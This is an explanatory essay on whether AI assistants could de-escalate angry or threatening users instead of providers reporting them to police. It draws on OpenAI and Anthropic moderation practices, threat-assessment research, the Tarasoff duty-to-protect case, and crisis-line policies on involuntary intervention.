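# De-escalation by AI assistants as an alternative to reporting angry users

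## What an assistant and its provider can do about a furious user

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that converse in ordinary language, and some of the people who use them are furious with somebody. De-escalation means talking with an angry person so that the anger and the risk of violence fall. An assistant can attempt it. The company that runs the assistant, its provider, can also report the user, which means telling the police or emergency services about him without his agreement. Suppose a user writes this on a Friday evening:

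"Derek Pohl got me written up for his own mistake. I'm going to smash his face in on Monday, I swear to God."

The user may have calmed down by Sunday, or he may be waiting for Derek in the car park on Monday morning. The assistant and its provider can respond in eight ways, several of which can be combined.

| Response | What it would mean here | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Treat the threat as a figure of speech and help with whatever he asks next, say an answer to the written warning | Assistant |
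| Calm | Acknowledge that he is angry, without agreeing that Derek deserves a beating | Assistant |
| Question | Ask whether he means it, whether he has a weapon, what he plans for Monday | Assistant |
| Refuse | Decline anything that would help him hurt Derek, such as finding the home address | Assistant |
| Hand over | Pass him, with his knowledge, to a person or service trained to help | Assistant, if the provider has arranged somewhere to send him |
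| End the chat | Close this conversation | Assistant or an automatic system |
| Ban | Close his account | Provider |
| Report | Tell the police about him | Provider |

Providers have milder penalties too. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists warnings and limits on access as well as termination.

### Who talks, who reads and who calls the police

The assistant talks with the user. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as violent threats, scan the chats and flag some of them. The provider's employees then read the flagged chats and decide what to do, a step called human review. Any report to the police comes from the provider, not the assistant.

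OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the full sequence for ChatGPT as of April 2026, starting with ChatGPT's own reply. OpenAI trains it to refuse instructions, tactics or planning that could enable violence, but to allow neutral questions about violence in history or the news. The April text mentions de-escalation only for users in distress or at risk of harming themselves. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, also applies it to people who may harm others. It says ChatGPT should de-escalate, withhold harmful details or steer the user towards something safer. In a February letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, promised that ChatGPT would direct users to helplines in their own region when it knows where they are.

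A practical difficulty is that a user may rage about Derek on Friday and ask an innocent-looking question about the office car park in a new chat on Sunday. For such cases OpenAI added "safety summaries", short factual notes on earlier warning signs. It keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only where there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's internal tests, safe responses in harm-to-others cases improved by 16% within long single conversations and by 52% across separate ones. The company published no starting rates, so it is hard to judge how good the result is. The tests counted whether ChatGPT gave the intended reply and could not measure whether a real angry person calmed down.

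While ChatGPT is answering, automated systems may flag the chat. Trained reviewers then assess the message alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss it as low risk, send it on for closer review, or conclude that the user has broken the rules or may commit violence. If the offence merits a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off the user's access immediately, including through other accounts, and the user can appeal. Most cases, including most bans for violence, end there.

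Staff investigate more deeply a limited number of cases that show signs of serious real-world harm. They assess the overall risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Imminent means that serious harm is likely soon unless someone acts. The user does not have to have stated the target, means and timing, a flexibility OpenAI added to its criteria after stricter earlier practice. The message about Derek gives a target and a day but no means beyond a fist, and a reviewer would have to read the rest of the conversation to judge whether the risk is credible.

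*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) cites OpenAI's count of more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or a little over two a day. Nobody outside the company can yet tell how many of those users were dangerous, or how many dangerous users the reviewers chose not to refer. OpenAI has promised a first safety report for early 2027.

OpenAI's published sequence does not include a step in which a reviewer has ChatGPT go back to the user with a question. The conversation and the review proceed separately. A ban, which may come well before any decision about contacting the police, ends any de-escalation ChatGPT had begun on that account.

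Anthropic, which runs Claude, divides the work similarly. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, its Safeguards Team builds the detection systems, and the company may warn, suspend or ban users who break its rules. It banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but that figure covers every kind of violation, including use from unsupported regions, so it doesn't show how many users were violent. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) describes the same sequence of an automatic flag, a human review and a call from the company to the police, and objects that Anthropic hasn't published the threshold for that call or how quickly it should follow.

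### Anger at the assistant, at Derek, or at oneself

Users are often furious with the assistant itself, and swear at it because it gave a wrong answer or refused a request. In these cases no third person is in danger, and the provider can treat the behavior as abuse of a service. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes one remedy. Claude may end a conversation with a persistently abusive user as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed. (Anthropic introduced this mainly in case Claude has welfare worth protecting, though the company says it is highly uncertain whether it does.) The user can open a new chat immediately. But Anthropic directs Claude not to end the conversation when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

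OpenAI has since moved the other way, at least for some users. Constantin reported that, under changes OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026, ChatGPT can automatically end a chat that shows signs of someone fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats. The two policies do not strictly contradict each other, because fixation and imminent risk are different conditions, but they could produce opposite results for a man who keeps coming back to what he will do on Monday.

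OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, according to The Mainstream's *OpenAI Confirms ChatGPT Messages Could Be Sent To Police* (2025). ChatGPT instead responds with empathy and points to a helpline. Handling self-harm separately from threats to others is sensible, but the same person can pose both dangers. *Threat Assessment* (Fein, Vossekuil and Holden, 1995) notes that research on workplace murders and on murders by people who stalked former partners points to suicide as a possible outcome alongside homicide. A user who is furious with Derek may also be a danger to himself, and an assistant that asks only about Derek would miss it.

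### Making a threat and posing one

The user has made a threat by saying he will do harm, but he may not pose one, in the sense of being on a path towards doing it. This distinction comes from threat assessment, the branch of police work that tries to stop planned attacks on particular people. Fein and colleagues write that some people who make threats ultimately pose them, many do not, and some people who pose a threat never make one.

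The best-known evidence is a US Secret Service study, *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 2000), of all 83 people known to have attacked a prominent public figure in the United States, or to have come close, between 1949 and 1996. None of the 43 who went through with an attack had sent the target a direct threat beforehand. Among all 83, fewer than a tenth had made a direct threat to the target or to a law enforcement agency. Yet two-thirds had said or written something to relatives, friends or colleagues, or in a diary, that suggested they were considering an attack.

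Chatting with an assistant is much more like writing in a diary or confiding in a friend than sending a letter to the victim. Providers may therefore hold the same kind of remarks that came before these attacks. They also hold a great many similar remarks from people who will never attack anyone, and the study gives little help in telling the two groups apart because it looked only at attackers.

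Anger in a message is also a poor guide to danger. Most of the 83 had histories of explosive, angry behaviour, but only half had ever been physically violent. Their attacks were hardly ever impulsive. The idea developed over weeks, months or even years, and some of them appeared normal throughout. A user who calmly asks which exit Derek uses and whether there is a camera over it should worry a reviewer more than one who types in capitals. Fein and colleagues direct investigators to look at whether the person has shown interest in particular targets, contacted them, followed or approached them, obtained or practised with a weapon, or considered harming himself or others. The Secret Service still starts from this approach, according to Police1's *How the Secret Service investigates threats before they become attacks*, and tries to establish whether a person has both the intent and the capability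 to carry out violence.

It is uncertain how far this applies to Derek. Fein and Vossekuil thought their approach would also help with stalking and workplace violence. But a punch in a car park takes much less preparation than an assassination, and anger in the moment may matter more in a case like that.

An angry person who makes no threat may still be dangerous, and reporting him may not prevent violence, as a case from 1993 shows. At an anti-abortion protest outside a doctor's home in Brookline, Massachusetts, a young man in a rage told the organiser that the killer of another abortion doctor was a hero. In her account he threatened nobody, but she thought he was unstable and alerted a police officer the same day. Twenty months later a gunman attacked two clinics in Brookline, killing two people and wounding five, and the authorities charged the same man, John Salvi.

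### What "alternative to reporting" can mean

The assistant can talk with the user as an alternative to reporting, with the provider never contacting the police, whatever the user says. In 2025, OpenAI described its handling of suicidal users in roughly these terms, and one crisis line refuses on principle to send the police to a caller who has not consented.

The assistant can question a furious user before the provider decides whether to report them. The provider then goes to the police only if the answers are alarming or the user doesn't answer. Whether to ask first depends on how long the questioning takes, what it is likely to reveal, and what the user could do in the meantime, all of which can be included in a calculation. In 2026, providers reported users for writing what those users later called a joke or a diary entry, and asking them about it earlier might have changed the decision.

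An assistant can also keep talking to a user who has been reported. Hostage negotiators do something similar when they keep a hostage-taker talking while armed officers wait outside. But a report can end the conversation, as in the Tarasoff case, where a therapist's report to campus police ended the patient's treatment.

Whichever meaning one has in mind, it matters whether an assistant can calm anyone at all, which is a question for experiments.

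### Talking first, or reporting at once

Most people who make threats never act on them, so a provider that reported every threat would mostly send police to people who were venting. Fein and Vossekuil list the reasons people threaten, which are to warn of an attack, to ask someone to stop them, to demand help or attention, and to express anger or distress. Most of these call for an answer, and the assistant can give one while the user is at his angriest. It can also immediately ask him what a reviewer would have to guess from a transcript. Fein and colleagues found that investigators' interviews were most productive when the interviewer was respectful, and said he should gather information and encourage the person to change his behaviour. They also warned that an interview can backfire. For example, a desperate, suicidal person who has been stalking a former partner may feel that time is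 running out and do something more extreme before the authorities lock him up. A police visit could have that effect on a user who had only needed someone to talk to. No one can undo that visit, whereas a provider can reverse a ban, as Anthropic did on 42,000 of the 398,000 appeals it received in the first half of 2026.

On the other side, an assistant knows only what the user types. He can lie to it or close the window, and it cannot take away a gun or stand at the office door. Police can speak to his family and colleagues, look up his record and arrange protection for Derek. Fein and Vossekuil say investigators should look into every threat, and they think a prompt response may have stopped many of the people who made one. If would-be assassins could seem normal while they planned, a user who sounds calmer after ten minutes may still intend harm. The warning about interviews may also apply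 to an assistant's questions, since a clumsy one could fix the user's mind on Derek or make him think he has little time left. OpenAI itself refers to "how quickly violent intent can move from words to action". Therapists in many American states already have a legal "duty to protect", which requires them to take reasonable steps for the safety of someone a patient threatens. Derek is at risk while the assistant talks, and he doesn't know about the conversation.

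## A therapist's report that ended the treatment: the Tarasoff case

In the summer of 1969 Tatiana Tarasoff was in Derek's position. A man had told a psychologist that he was going to kill her, and she did not know. The psychologist reported him to the police, who let him go, and two months later he killed her. Her parents' lawsuit established American therapists' duty to protect.

The man was Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California at Berkeley. As Buckner and Firestone recount in *Where the Public Peril Begins* (2000), he met Tarasoff at folk dancing classes in the autumn of 1968, and when she kissed him on New Year's Eve he thought it was the start of a serious relationship. She told him it was not. He became depressed, neglected his studies, and told a friend he thought of killing her by blowing up her room. He improved after she left for Brazil the following summer,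 and at a friend's suggestion he went to the university's hospital for help.

On 18 August, in his ninth session, Poddar told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he would kill a girl when she came back from Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify. Two days later Moore spoke to the campus police and wrote to their chief. He gave a diagnosis of acute and severe paranoid schizophrenia, and asked officers to take Poddar to a hospital, where Moore would sign an order to hold him for 72 hours. He also warned them that Poddar could seem quite rational.

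The officers who picked Poddar up found him rational, had him promise to stay away from Tarasoff and released him. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return the letter, ordered Moore's notes destroyed and told staff to take no further steps to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded her brother to share an apartment with him near her home, and on 27 October, soon after her return, he went to her house and killed her. The California Supreme Court's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) sets out most of these events as the parents alleged them. The university and the family settled in 1977, so no jury decided whether the therapists had been negligent.

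When the court first ruled on the case in 1974, it thought the report had ended the treatment. The judges wrote that Poddar broke off all contact with the hospital after his encounter with the police, and that further therapy might have led him to give up his plan (*Tarasoff v. The Regents of the University of California*, FindLaw). But Buckner and Firestone point out that the criminal judgments the court relied on date the break to October, after Tarasoff had come home. If that is right, Poddar kept seeing Moore for weeks after the police released him, and Tarasoff's return may have had more to do with his leaving treatment than the report did.

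In either version, the report failed to protect her. Moore told the police that Poddar was dangerous and left the next decision to them, which is roughly what a provider does when it refers a user. The officers questioned Poddar and believed his answers. An assistant could make the same mistake if it asks a furious user whether he means it and accepts a calm "no".

### From warning to protecting

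American law does not generally require people to control another person's behaviour or to warn those he might hurt. Courts make an exception for someone who has a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim. In 1974 the California court held that a therapist has such a relationship with a patient, and must warn when he concludes, or should conclude, that a warning is essential to avert danger. The judges also held that people who add to a danger must warn those it threatens, and that the "bungled" attempt to confine Poddar might have put him off therapy and made him more dangerous. On this second ground, the parents could sue the police as well.

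The court reheard the case, and its 1976 ruling replaced the first. The court dropped the argument about the bungled confinement and the claim against the police. Therapists still owe a duty, but it now requires them to use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The duty arises when a therapist determines, or should have determined by the standards of the profession, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone. The therapist may have to warn the victim, notify the police, or take "whatever other steps are reasonably necessary under the circumstances".

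Moore had notified the police, but the California Supreme Court still allowed the parents to sue because nobody had warned their daughter. Justice Mosk, who agreed with only part of the ruling, doubted that Moore should have been required to do more than call the police.

The American Psychiatric Association had told the court that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The majority accepted that prediction is difficult, but replied that the risk of unnecessary warnings was worth taking because warnings may save lives. Still, the judges didn't want therapists to pass on threats routinely. They wrote that patients carry out few of the many threats they voice, so a therapist should break a confidence only when necessary to avert danger, and then discreetly.

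### Meeting the duty without a report

Other courts and professional bodies have since specified what some of the "other steps" could be. Wisconsin's supreme court, in a case that Buckner and Firestone describe, held that protection can include reassessing the patient, changing his medication or committing him to hospital. In 1987 the American Psychiatric Association drafted a model law for states to adopt. Under it, a doctor would meet the duty by telling the victim or the police, arranging for the patient to enter hospital voluntarily, or starting proceedings to commit him. The draft also allowed other reasonable precautions.

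California legislation that took effect in 2013 settled that therapists have a duty to protect and no separate duty to warn. According to *No duty to warn in California* (2014), a therapist who warns both the victim and the police gains immunity from being sued, but the law requires neither warning. A therapist who thinks a warning would make the patient more dangerous can protect the victim some other way, and is liable only if that alternative is negligent. Therapists who fear being sued still have a reason to report, because they may have to defend any other choice in court.

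*Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 states that impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 that permit therapists to disclose a threat but don't require it, and four that recognise no duty.

Buckner and Firestone's advice to therapists is close to talking first and keeping a report in reserve. They suggest seeing the patient more often, starting or increasing medication, watching him closely, and discussing with him what carrying out the violence would mean. These measures depend on the patient coming back. In their view, the therapist should break confidentiality only if the measures seem unlikely to protect the victim, and should tell the patient beforehand.

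### Does the threat of disclosure keep dangerous people away?

Justice Clark, who dissented with one colleague, predicted that the duty would cause more violence than it prevented. Some potentially violent people would avoid therapy for fear of exposure. Those who did come would say less, and a therapist who reported a patient would destroy the trust that made treatment work. Clark also thought the duty would harm many patients, since few are violent but a huge number make threats. A therapist who could be sued for guessing wrong would, when in doubt, usually issue a warning or have the patient committed. Some patients who would have stayed peaceful under treatment would then become violent without it.

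Clark cited a survey in which five out of seven people said they would be less likely to tell a psychiatrist everything without an assurance of confidentiality. He also cited 989 people whom psychiatrists had judged too dangerous for ordinary mental hospitals. After a US Supreme Court decision, the authorities moved them to ordinary hospitals anyway, and within a year only seven had done or threatened anything serious enough to be sent back. The psychiatrists' predictions were very poor, though these figures make them look somewhat worse than they were, because more than half of the group stayed on as voluntary patients, with staff around them.

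The majority called the predicted harm to therapy speculative. An earlier ruling had allowed courts to compel some disclosures from therapists, and the judges saw no sign that therapy in California had suffered. Since 1965, the state's evidence law had also denied the usual privilege to a patient's words when disclosure was necessary to prevent danger. Patients therefore already lacked complete secrecy. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a patient may never have heard of a rule about evidence in court but would surely notice if his therapist called the police.

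Buckner and Firestone summarise three large surveys of therapists conducted after the ruling, which found that therapists asked more about violence, worried more about lawsuits and grew warier of violent patients, though most went on treating them. In the last survey, of 1,800 Californian psychotherapists about a decade after the ruling, 90% had warned a potential victim. Nearly all said they would have felt ethically obliged to do so even without the law. In a smaller study in San Francisco, almost half of 46 psychiatrists in training had given such a warning. The warnings had little effect on treatment, and most of the potential victims already knew about the threat. Buckner and Firestone conclude there is no evidence that patients have stayed away from therapy or held back in it.

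That is an overstatement. Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, an economics dissertation, reports less reassuring figures from two of the same surveys. In one, a quarter of therapists reported that patients had become more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts. In the other, 60% thought patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. Edwards acknowledges that therapists who resent the duty have a motive to exaggerate its harm. Surveys of therapists also can't count people who never made an appointment.

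Edwards therefore used death certificates from 1981 to 2003 to compare each state's homicide rate before and after its law changed. States had adopted their rules at different times, and some required therapists to act while others only permitted it. The statistical model controlled for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes in each year, and each state's own trend, as well as unemployment, police spending, suicide rates, the number of psychologists and many other factors. The published version, *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014), reports that requiring therapists to act raised the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5%.

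Several checks in the 2011 version suggest that the effect is real. Laws that only permitted disclosure made no clear difference. When Edwards left out killings by strangers, the estimated effect of mandatory laws was about seven percentage points larger. This is what one would expect if the laws were responsible, because patients usually threaten someone they know. The laws had no consistent relationship with manslaughter, car theft, larceny or robbery, so a general rise in crime is a less likely explanation.

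Even so, a 5% rise in homicides is hard to believe. Edwards cites a British estimate that people in recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the American share were similar, killings by such people would have had to increase by half to raise the total by 5%. The figure is easier to accept if the laws had kept many of the additional killers out of treatment altogether. Edwards thinks this is possible, but the data do not show whether any killer had been a patient, whether fewer people sought therapy, or whether therapists turned risky patients away.

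Crack cocaine could also have distorted the result. About half the states had some version of the duty by 1986, and crack was probably behind many inner-city killings in that decade. Edwards had no good measure of crack use, so he combined federal cocaine arrests with drug-related deaths. If crack reached some states at about the time they adopted a mandatory duty, killings related to crack could appear in the model as an effect of the law. The finding needs replication, and as of March 2025 the research index EconPapers listed only one later work that cited it.

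The deterrence argument applies to an assistant only if users know that the provider may report them. Some helpline callers fear that the helpline will send police or an ambulance without their consent. A user with the same fear can stop mentioning Derek, and then the assistant has no chance to calm the user and the provider gets no warning.

### Would the duty fit an AI provider?

Moore had diagnosed Poddar and seen him for several sessions. He could also seek to have him hospitalised, although his superior blocked this. An assistant can't make a clinical diagnosis, adjust a user's medication or admit him to hospital, and it may have had only one conversation with him. It therefore lacks most of the measures that let a therapist protect a victim without making a report. It can keep talking, hand the conversation over or ban the user, but a ban is a poor substitute for hospital admission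 because the user remains free to go to the intended victim.

Lior raises further difficulties. If trained therapists struggle to predict violence, it isn't obvious that a company's moderators would do better. A therapist has a limited number of patients, but an AI company has millions of users, many of whom use violent language. A broad duty would therefore produce many false alarms and could turn into surveillance. There is also often no identifiable victim, although Derek is named. The California Supreme Court said it would sometimes be unreasonable to make a therapist interrogate a patient to identify the victim, but an assistant could easily ask.

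The duty may suit AI companies better than therapists in one respect. Therapists must break a strong promise of confidentiality to make a report, and Lior notes that software companies have made no comparable promise. OpenAI's founder has suggested that the law might protect conversations with AI tools as it protects those with therapists. In Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026), the law scholar Ryan Calo answers that this protection need not apply when harm is pending. AI companies that seek the protection may also find it hard to refuse the duty that therapists have.

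Lior favours a narrow duty for cases in which an automated system has flagged the user and people have reviewed the conversation. This happened with the Tumbler Ridge shooter, whom OpenAI banned but did not report. A broader duty might tempt companies to stop monitoring so that they could plead ignorance, although Lior expects courts to reject that excuse. Lior wrote that, as of April 2026, the courts had not worked out what liability applies when AI causes harm.

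The judges in Tarasoff based the duty to act on the special relationship between therapist and patient, and declined to decide whether foreseeing the harm would be enough without one. The ruling is narrower than Fortune (2026) suggests in its summary that someone who has special knowledge of a serious threat and can address it may have to act. The campus police had read Moore's letter and spoken to Poddar, but they owed Tarasoff no warning because they had no such relationship with her or with Poddar. Before applying this duty to an AI provider, a court would have to find that the provider's relationship with its users is special in the same sense.

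The question that divided Mosk from the majority would then arise. Mosk wanted a duty only where the therapist had actually predicted violence. For a provider, that would mean its reviewers had concluded the user was dangerous. Under the majority's rule, a judge could also ask what competent reviewers should have concluded, although chat review lacks settled professional standards. A stalking victim's lawsuit against OpenAI may test the point. According to eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions*, she alleges that her stalker's account was deactivated in August 2025 after an automated safety flag, and that OpenAI restored it after a human review.

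## Crisis lines that send the police without consent, and one that refuses

Crisis lines have decided for decades when to send help to people who haven't agreed to it. The largest in the United States is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 local centres that people can call, text or message online. The nonprofit Vibrant Emotional Health runs it with federal funding. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) counts 23.3 million contacts since 988 replaced the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline in July 2022. A 988 counsellor first talks with the caller. If the caller seems about to kill himself and won't cooperate, the counsellor must ask the emergency services to go to him whether or not he agrees, which is called an involuntary intervention. Trans Lifeline, a hotline that trans people run for one another, refuses to send emergency services without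 the caller's consent.

Both organisations made their rules mainly for callers who may harm themselves. The user who is furious with Derek may harm someone else, and Derek hasn't agreed to bear any risk while an assistant tries to calm the user.

### From the first question to the dispatch

Every centre in the network must follow 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024). Counsellors ask all callers, whatever they rang about, whether they have thought about suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. A companion guide, 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)* (2024), recommends asking within about five minutes, or within five to seven messages in a text conversation. Someone who has already taken an overdose may need an ambulance before anything else.

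If the caller has had suicidal thoughts, the counsellor explores how much the caller wants to die, whether he intends to kill himself, whether he is capable of it, and what might hold him back, such as people who support him. 988 considers him at imminent risk if the counsellor believes he is likely to seriously harm or kill himself "in the very near future" unless somebody acts, but it doesn't define that period in hours or days.

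The counsellor then tries to get the caller to help make himself safe, using the least invasive measure that will work. The caller might agree on a safety plan, get rid of his pills, ask a relative to stay with him or take himself to hospital. He might also accept a visit from a mobile crisis team, which usually consists of mental health workers.

The counsellor must call the emergency services without the person's agreement if these efforts fail or a suicide attempt is already under way, and may not do so otherwise. Someone standing on a bridge or holding a gun has already acted, but 988 Lifeline still expects counsellors to try to talk him into a safer position before they request a dispatch.

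Afterwards the centre must confirm that the emergency services reached him. A supervisor must be available for advice at all hours and must review every dispatch, ideally within 72 hours. The review form has boxes for whether the counsellor tried to de-escalate, sought consent and exhausted every other option. OpenAI's reviewers, by contrast, have no published way to ask the user a question before they decide.

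### What changed between 2011 and 2024

The network first wrote these rules because centres were sending help too rarely. In 2003 and 2004, Mishara and colleagues monitored 33 calls from people in the middle of a suicide attempt. Counsellors were known to have sent emergency services to six of them. Eight callers changed their minds, and in ten cases the counsellor did not start a rescue.

The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline responded with its *Lifeline Policy for Helping Callers at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2010), usually called the 2011 policy, which centres had to follow from January 2012. It already put cooperation first and made "active rescue", its term for involuntary intervention, a last resort. The exception was attempts in progress, when centres had to get the caller medical care as soon as possible. Centres also had to have caller ID or another way to locate callers.

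In December 2022, 988 Lifeline replaced the policy it had opened under with its *988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2022). The new policy required centres to review every dispatch, which had previously only been recommended, and to look for local alternatives to 911, the American emergency number. It also dropped the term "active rescue". Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America that "in a functional way, it is not that different". That is true of the central rule, under which a caller at imminent risk who would not cooperate could still expect responders to be sent.

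The June 2024 revision kept this rule almost word for word. It required centres to check that a mobile crisis team sent against a caller's wishes had reached him. The new guide specified that an intervention counts as voluntary only if nobody coerced the caller into it. 988 also announced compulsory training on the dangers of police visits, and listed the search for alternatives to 911 among the updates, although the 2022 version already required it. The network updated the guide in February 2025 and scheduled a review of the policy itself for May 2026, but the 2024 text still appears to be current.

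### How often counsellors send somebody

*What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024), the white paper with Vibrant's most detailed figures, combines reports from centres that answered 1,968,317 calls between October 2019 and September 2023. Counsellors sent emergency services on 38,759 of those calls, or 2.0%, with or without the caller's agreement. Involuntary dispatches made up about 0.8% of all calls. However, most callers are in no immediate danger, and counsellors judged only 66,209 calls, about one in thirty, to involve imminent risk.

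Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016), in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, studied a much smaller set of calls in more detail. From February to September 2012, counsellors at eight centres filled in a four-page form right after any call in which they thought the caller was at imminent risk, even if the danger had passed by the end of the call. 132 counsellors described 491 calls.

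| Result of an imminent-risk call | Gould and colleagues, 491 calls | Drapeau, 66,209 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency services sent with the caller's agreement | 19.1% | 25.3% |
| Emergency services sent without it | 24.6% | 24.8% |
| Emergency services sent, but caller not found | Not counted separately | 8.4% |
| Danger fell enough to make emergency services unnecessary | 39.1% | No usable figure |

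On about three-quarters of the calls that Gould and colleagues studied, callers agreed to at least one measure, most often something they would do themselves to reduce the danger. Talking was much less effective once an attempt had begun. Of 99 such calls, counsellors sent emergency services without consent on 47.5% and with consent on 30.3%. They judged on only ten that they had removed the need for a rescue.

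Whether counsellors intervened without consent also depended on how the conversation went. They did so on 18% of calls where they felt the caller was engaging with them, and on 54% where they felt he wasn't. This may partly reflect hindsight, because they rated the caller's engagement after deciding what to do. Volunteers intervened without consent on 43% of their calls and paid staff on 24%. The two groups may have received different kinds of calls, but a caller's chance of a police visit may also have depended on who answered.

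Neither set of figures shows whether the decisions were right. Gould and colleagues relied on the counsellors' own accounts and did not follow the callers afterwards, so a counsellor who wrongly felt that the danger had passed might never have found out.

Drapeau's data have further gaps. Centres counted dispatches and imminent-risk calls separately, so some dispatches may not have followed a judgment of imminent risk. The centres also reported more calls on which "suicide risk was reduced" than calls with any imminent risk, so they evidently did not all use the categories in the same way. Reporting was voluntary, and the number of participating centres fell from 92 to 20 over the four years. In an older sample from 2007, the share of calls leading to a dispatch ranged from 0.5% at one centre to 8.5% at another. The figures also do not separate police from paramedics, as CBS News' *Will 988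 call the police?* pointed out.

Trans Lifeline's researchers think 988's 2% figure is much too low. In *The Problem With 988*, Leigh, Latty and colleagues (2024) cite a 2022 survey in which states reported that crisis lines sent police on an average of 3.6% of calls, and 17.3% in the highest state. But the survey covered other crisis lines as well as 988, and a few states with very high figures pulled the average up. The median was 2.0%, but this doesn't confirm 988's figure, because it counts only police. 988's 2% also includes ambulances, which the survey counted separately, with a median of 1.1%. In July 2022, Leigh and colleagues asked the federal agency that oversees 988 for its records. The agency acknowledged the request two years later and supplied nothing on emergency interventions.

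### Why Trans Lifeline refuses

Trans Lifeline will not send emergency services to a caller in danger unless the caller asks for them. Its *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* argues that an unwanted visit can add to the problems that make trans people suicidal. Police may mistreat the caller. A young person may have to reveal that they are trans when explaining to their family why officers are at the door. An ambulance bill can cost a poor caller their home, and a record of involuntary commitment can make it harder to get gender-affirming surgery.

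The organisation also argues that people won't talk without a guarantee that nobody will contact the authorities. Callers have said that without one they would not discuss even walking the dog. In 2015 Trans Lifeline surveyed about 800 trans people, of whom about 70% had never called a suicide hotline. More than half of those said they had felt unsafe calling one in a crisis. About a quarter of all respondents had dealt with police or emergency staff because of a crisis call. That share is surprisingly high given that only about 30% had called a hotline, unless it includes calls that other people made about them. The survey is therefore better evidence that many trans people fear hotlines than of how often hotlines send police or emergency staff.

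The fear extends well beyond trans people. Drapeau cites a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults in which 41% were concerned that 988 would send law enforcement if they used it, and 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital. CBS News, reporting the same poll, put the share worried about either at about one in five. Even one in five is many times the actual rate of involuntary dispatch.

For their report against 988, Leigh and colleagues collected 210 survey responses and interviewed 26 people who had been through mental health crises. Some avoided hotlines because of the risk of an unwanted visit. Others called but were careful about what they disclosed, and one described the safety questions as a "gate that you have to pass in order to receive the help". People who had received emergency visits described police violence, forced medication, and physical and sexual assault. Some lost jobs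 or became more suicidal afterwards. Leigh and colleagues want crisis lines to end involuntary intervention and suicide risk assessments. Until then, they want counsellors to tell callers at the start that an intervention is possible.

These accounts show that serious harm happens, but 210 responses gathered by an advocacy campaign can't show how often. In Trans Lifeline's *Unveiling the Risks of 988 with PsychForce Report TV*, a member of the campaign says that police perceived at least one in four of the people they killed in the United States as having a mental illness. That figure covers all police encounters, most of which did not start with a crisis line. Some researchers have also linked involuntary admission to more suicide attempts after discharge. But hospitals presumably admit the people at greatest risk, so some of that difference would exist even if admission did no harm.

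Still, 988 accepts most of the criticism. 988 Lifeline's *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention* (2024) acknowledges that police encounters can injure or kill people in distress, and that an involuntary intervention can cause trauma and shame and deter someone from seeking help again. It also describes the effectiveness of a police response in preventing suicide as questionable.

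### Callers who cannot or will not consent

The 988 Lifeline still allows involuntary intervention for callers who might otherwise die. It argues that suicidal people are usually ambivalent until the end, and that anyone who calls a suicide prevention line probably has some wish to live. Severe distress can also stop them from seeing any other way out, and psychosis, alcohol or drugs may further impair their judgment, so their refusal of help may not be a considered decision.

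The argument is hard to answer when a caller has taken an overdose and is losing consciousness. Drapeau told CBS News that someone who had injured himself during the call would need a response, and doubted that crisis lines could abolish all involuntary interventions. Trans Lifeline's rule would leave such a caller without an ambulance unless he had asked for one. But the argument from ambivalence is not enough to justify 988's policy, because if nearly everyone who calls has some wish to live, that is as good a reason to keep talking as to send the police.

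Critics also question whether counsellors can identify which callers are about to die. Leigh and colleagues cite a review of 50 years of research that found professional risk assessments no better than guessing at predicting suicide. This is a serious objection to sending police on the basis of a caller's plan and history of attempts. It is weaker when the caller says he has just swallowed pills, because the counsellor is then responding to an injury and has little to predict. 988's current policy permits involuntary intervention in both situations.

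No study appears to have compared what happens to callers under the two policies. A 2021 presentation for the National Academies listed the outcomes of different types of dispatch among the questions that future evaluations of 988 should answer. A fair comparison would be difficult because Trans Lifeline's callers differ from 988's, many callers give no name, and researchers would need to know who died later. They would also have to count the people who never called because they feared the police, the same problem that surveys of therapists had after the Tarasoff ruling. Without such a comparison, neither service can show whether involuntary intervention prevents more deaths than it causes.

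### When the caller threatens somebody else

Trans Lifeline is the crisis line most opposed to involuntary intervention, but its refusal does not extend to a user like Derek's colleague. It will contact the authorities without the caller's agreement only when the law on child abuse requires it or when there is "a credible threat to a third party". It doesn't explain how an operator should decide that a threat is credible. On another page, *Why to not call the police on trans people in crisis*, it promises callers in crisis that it won't call the police unless they explicitly ask, and omits these exceptions.

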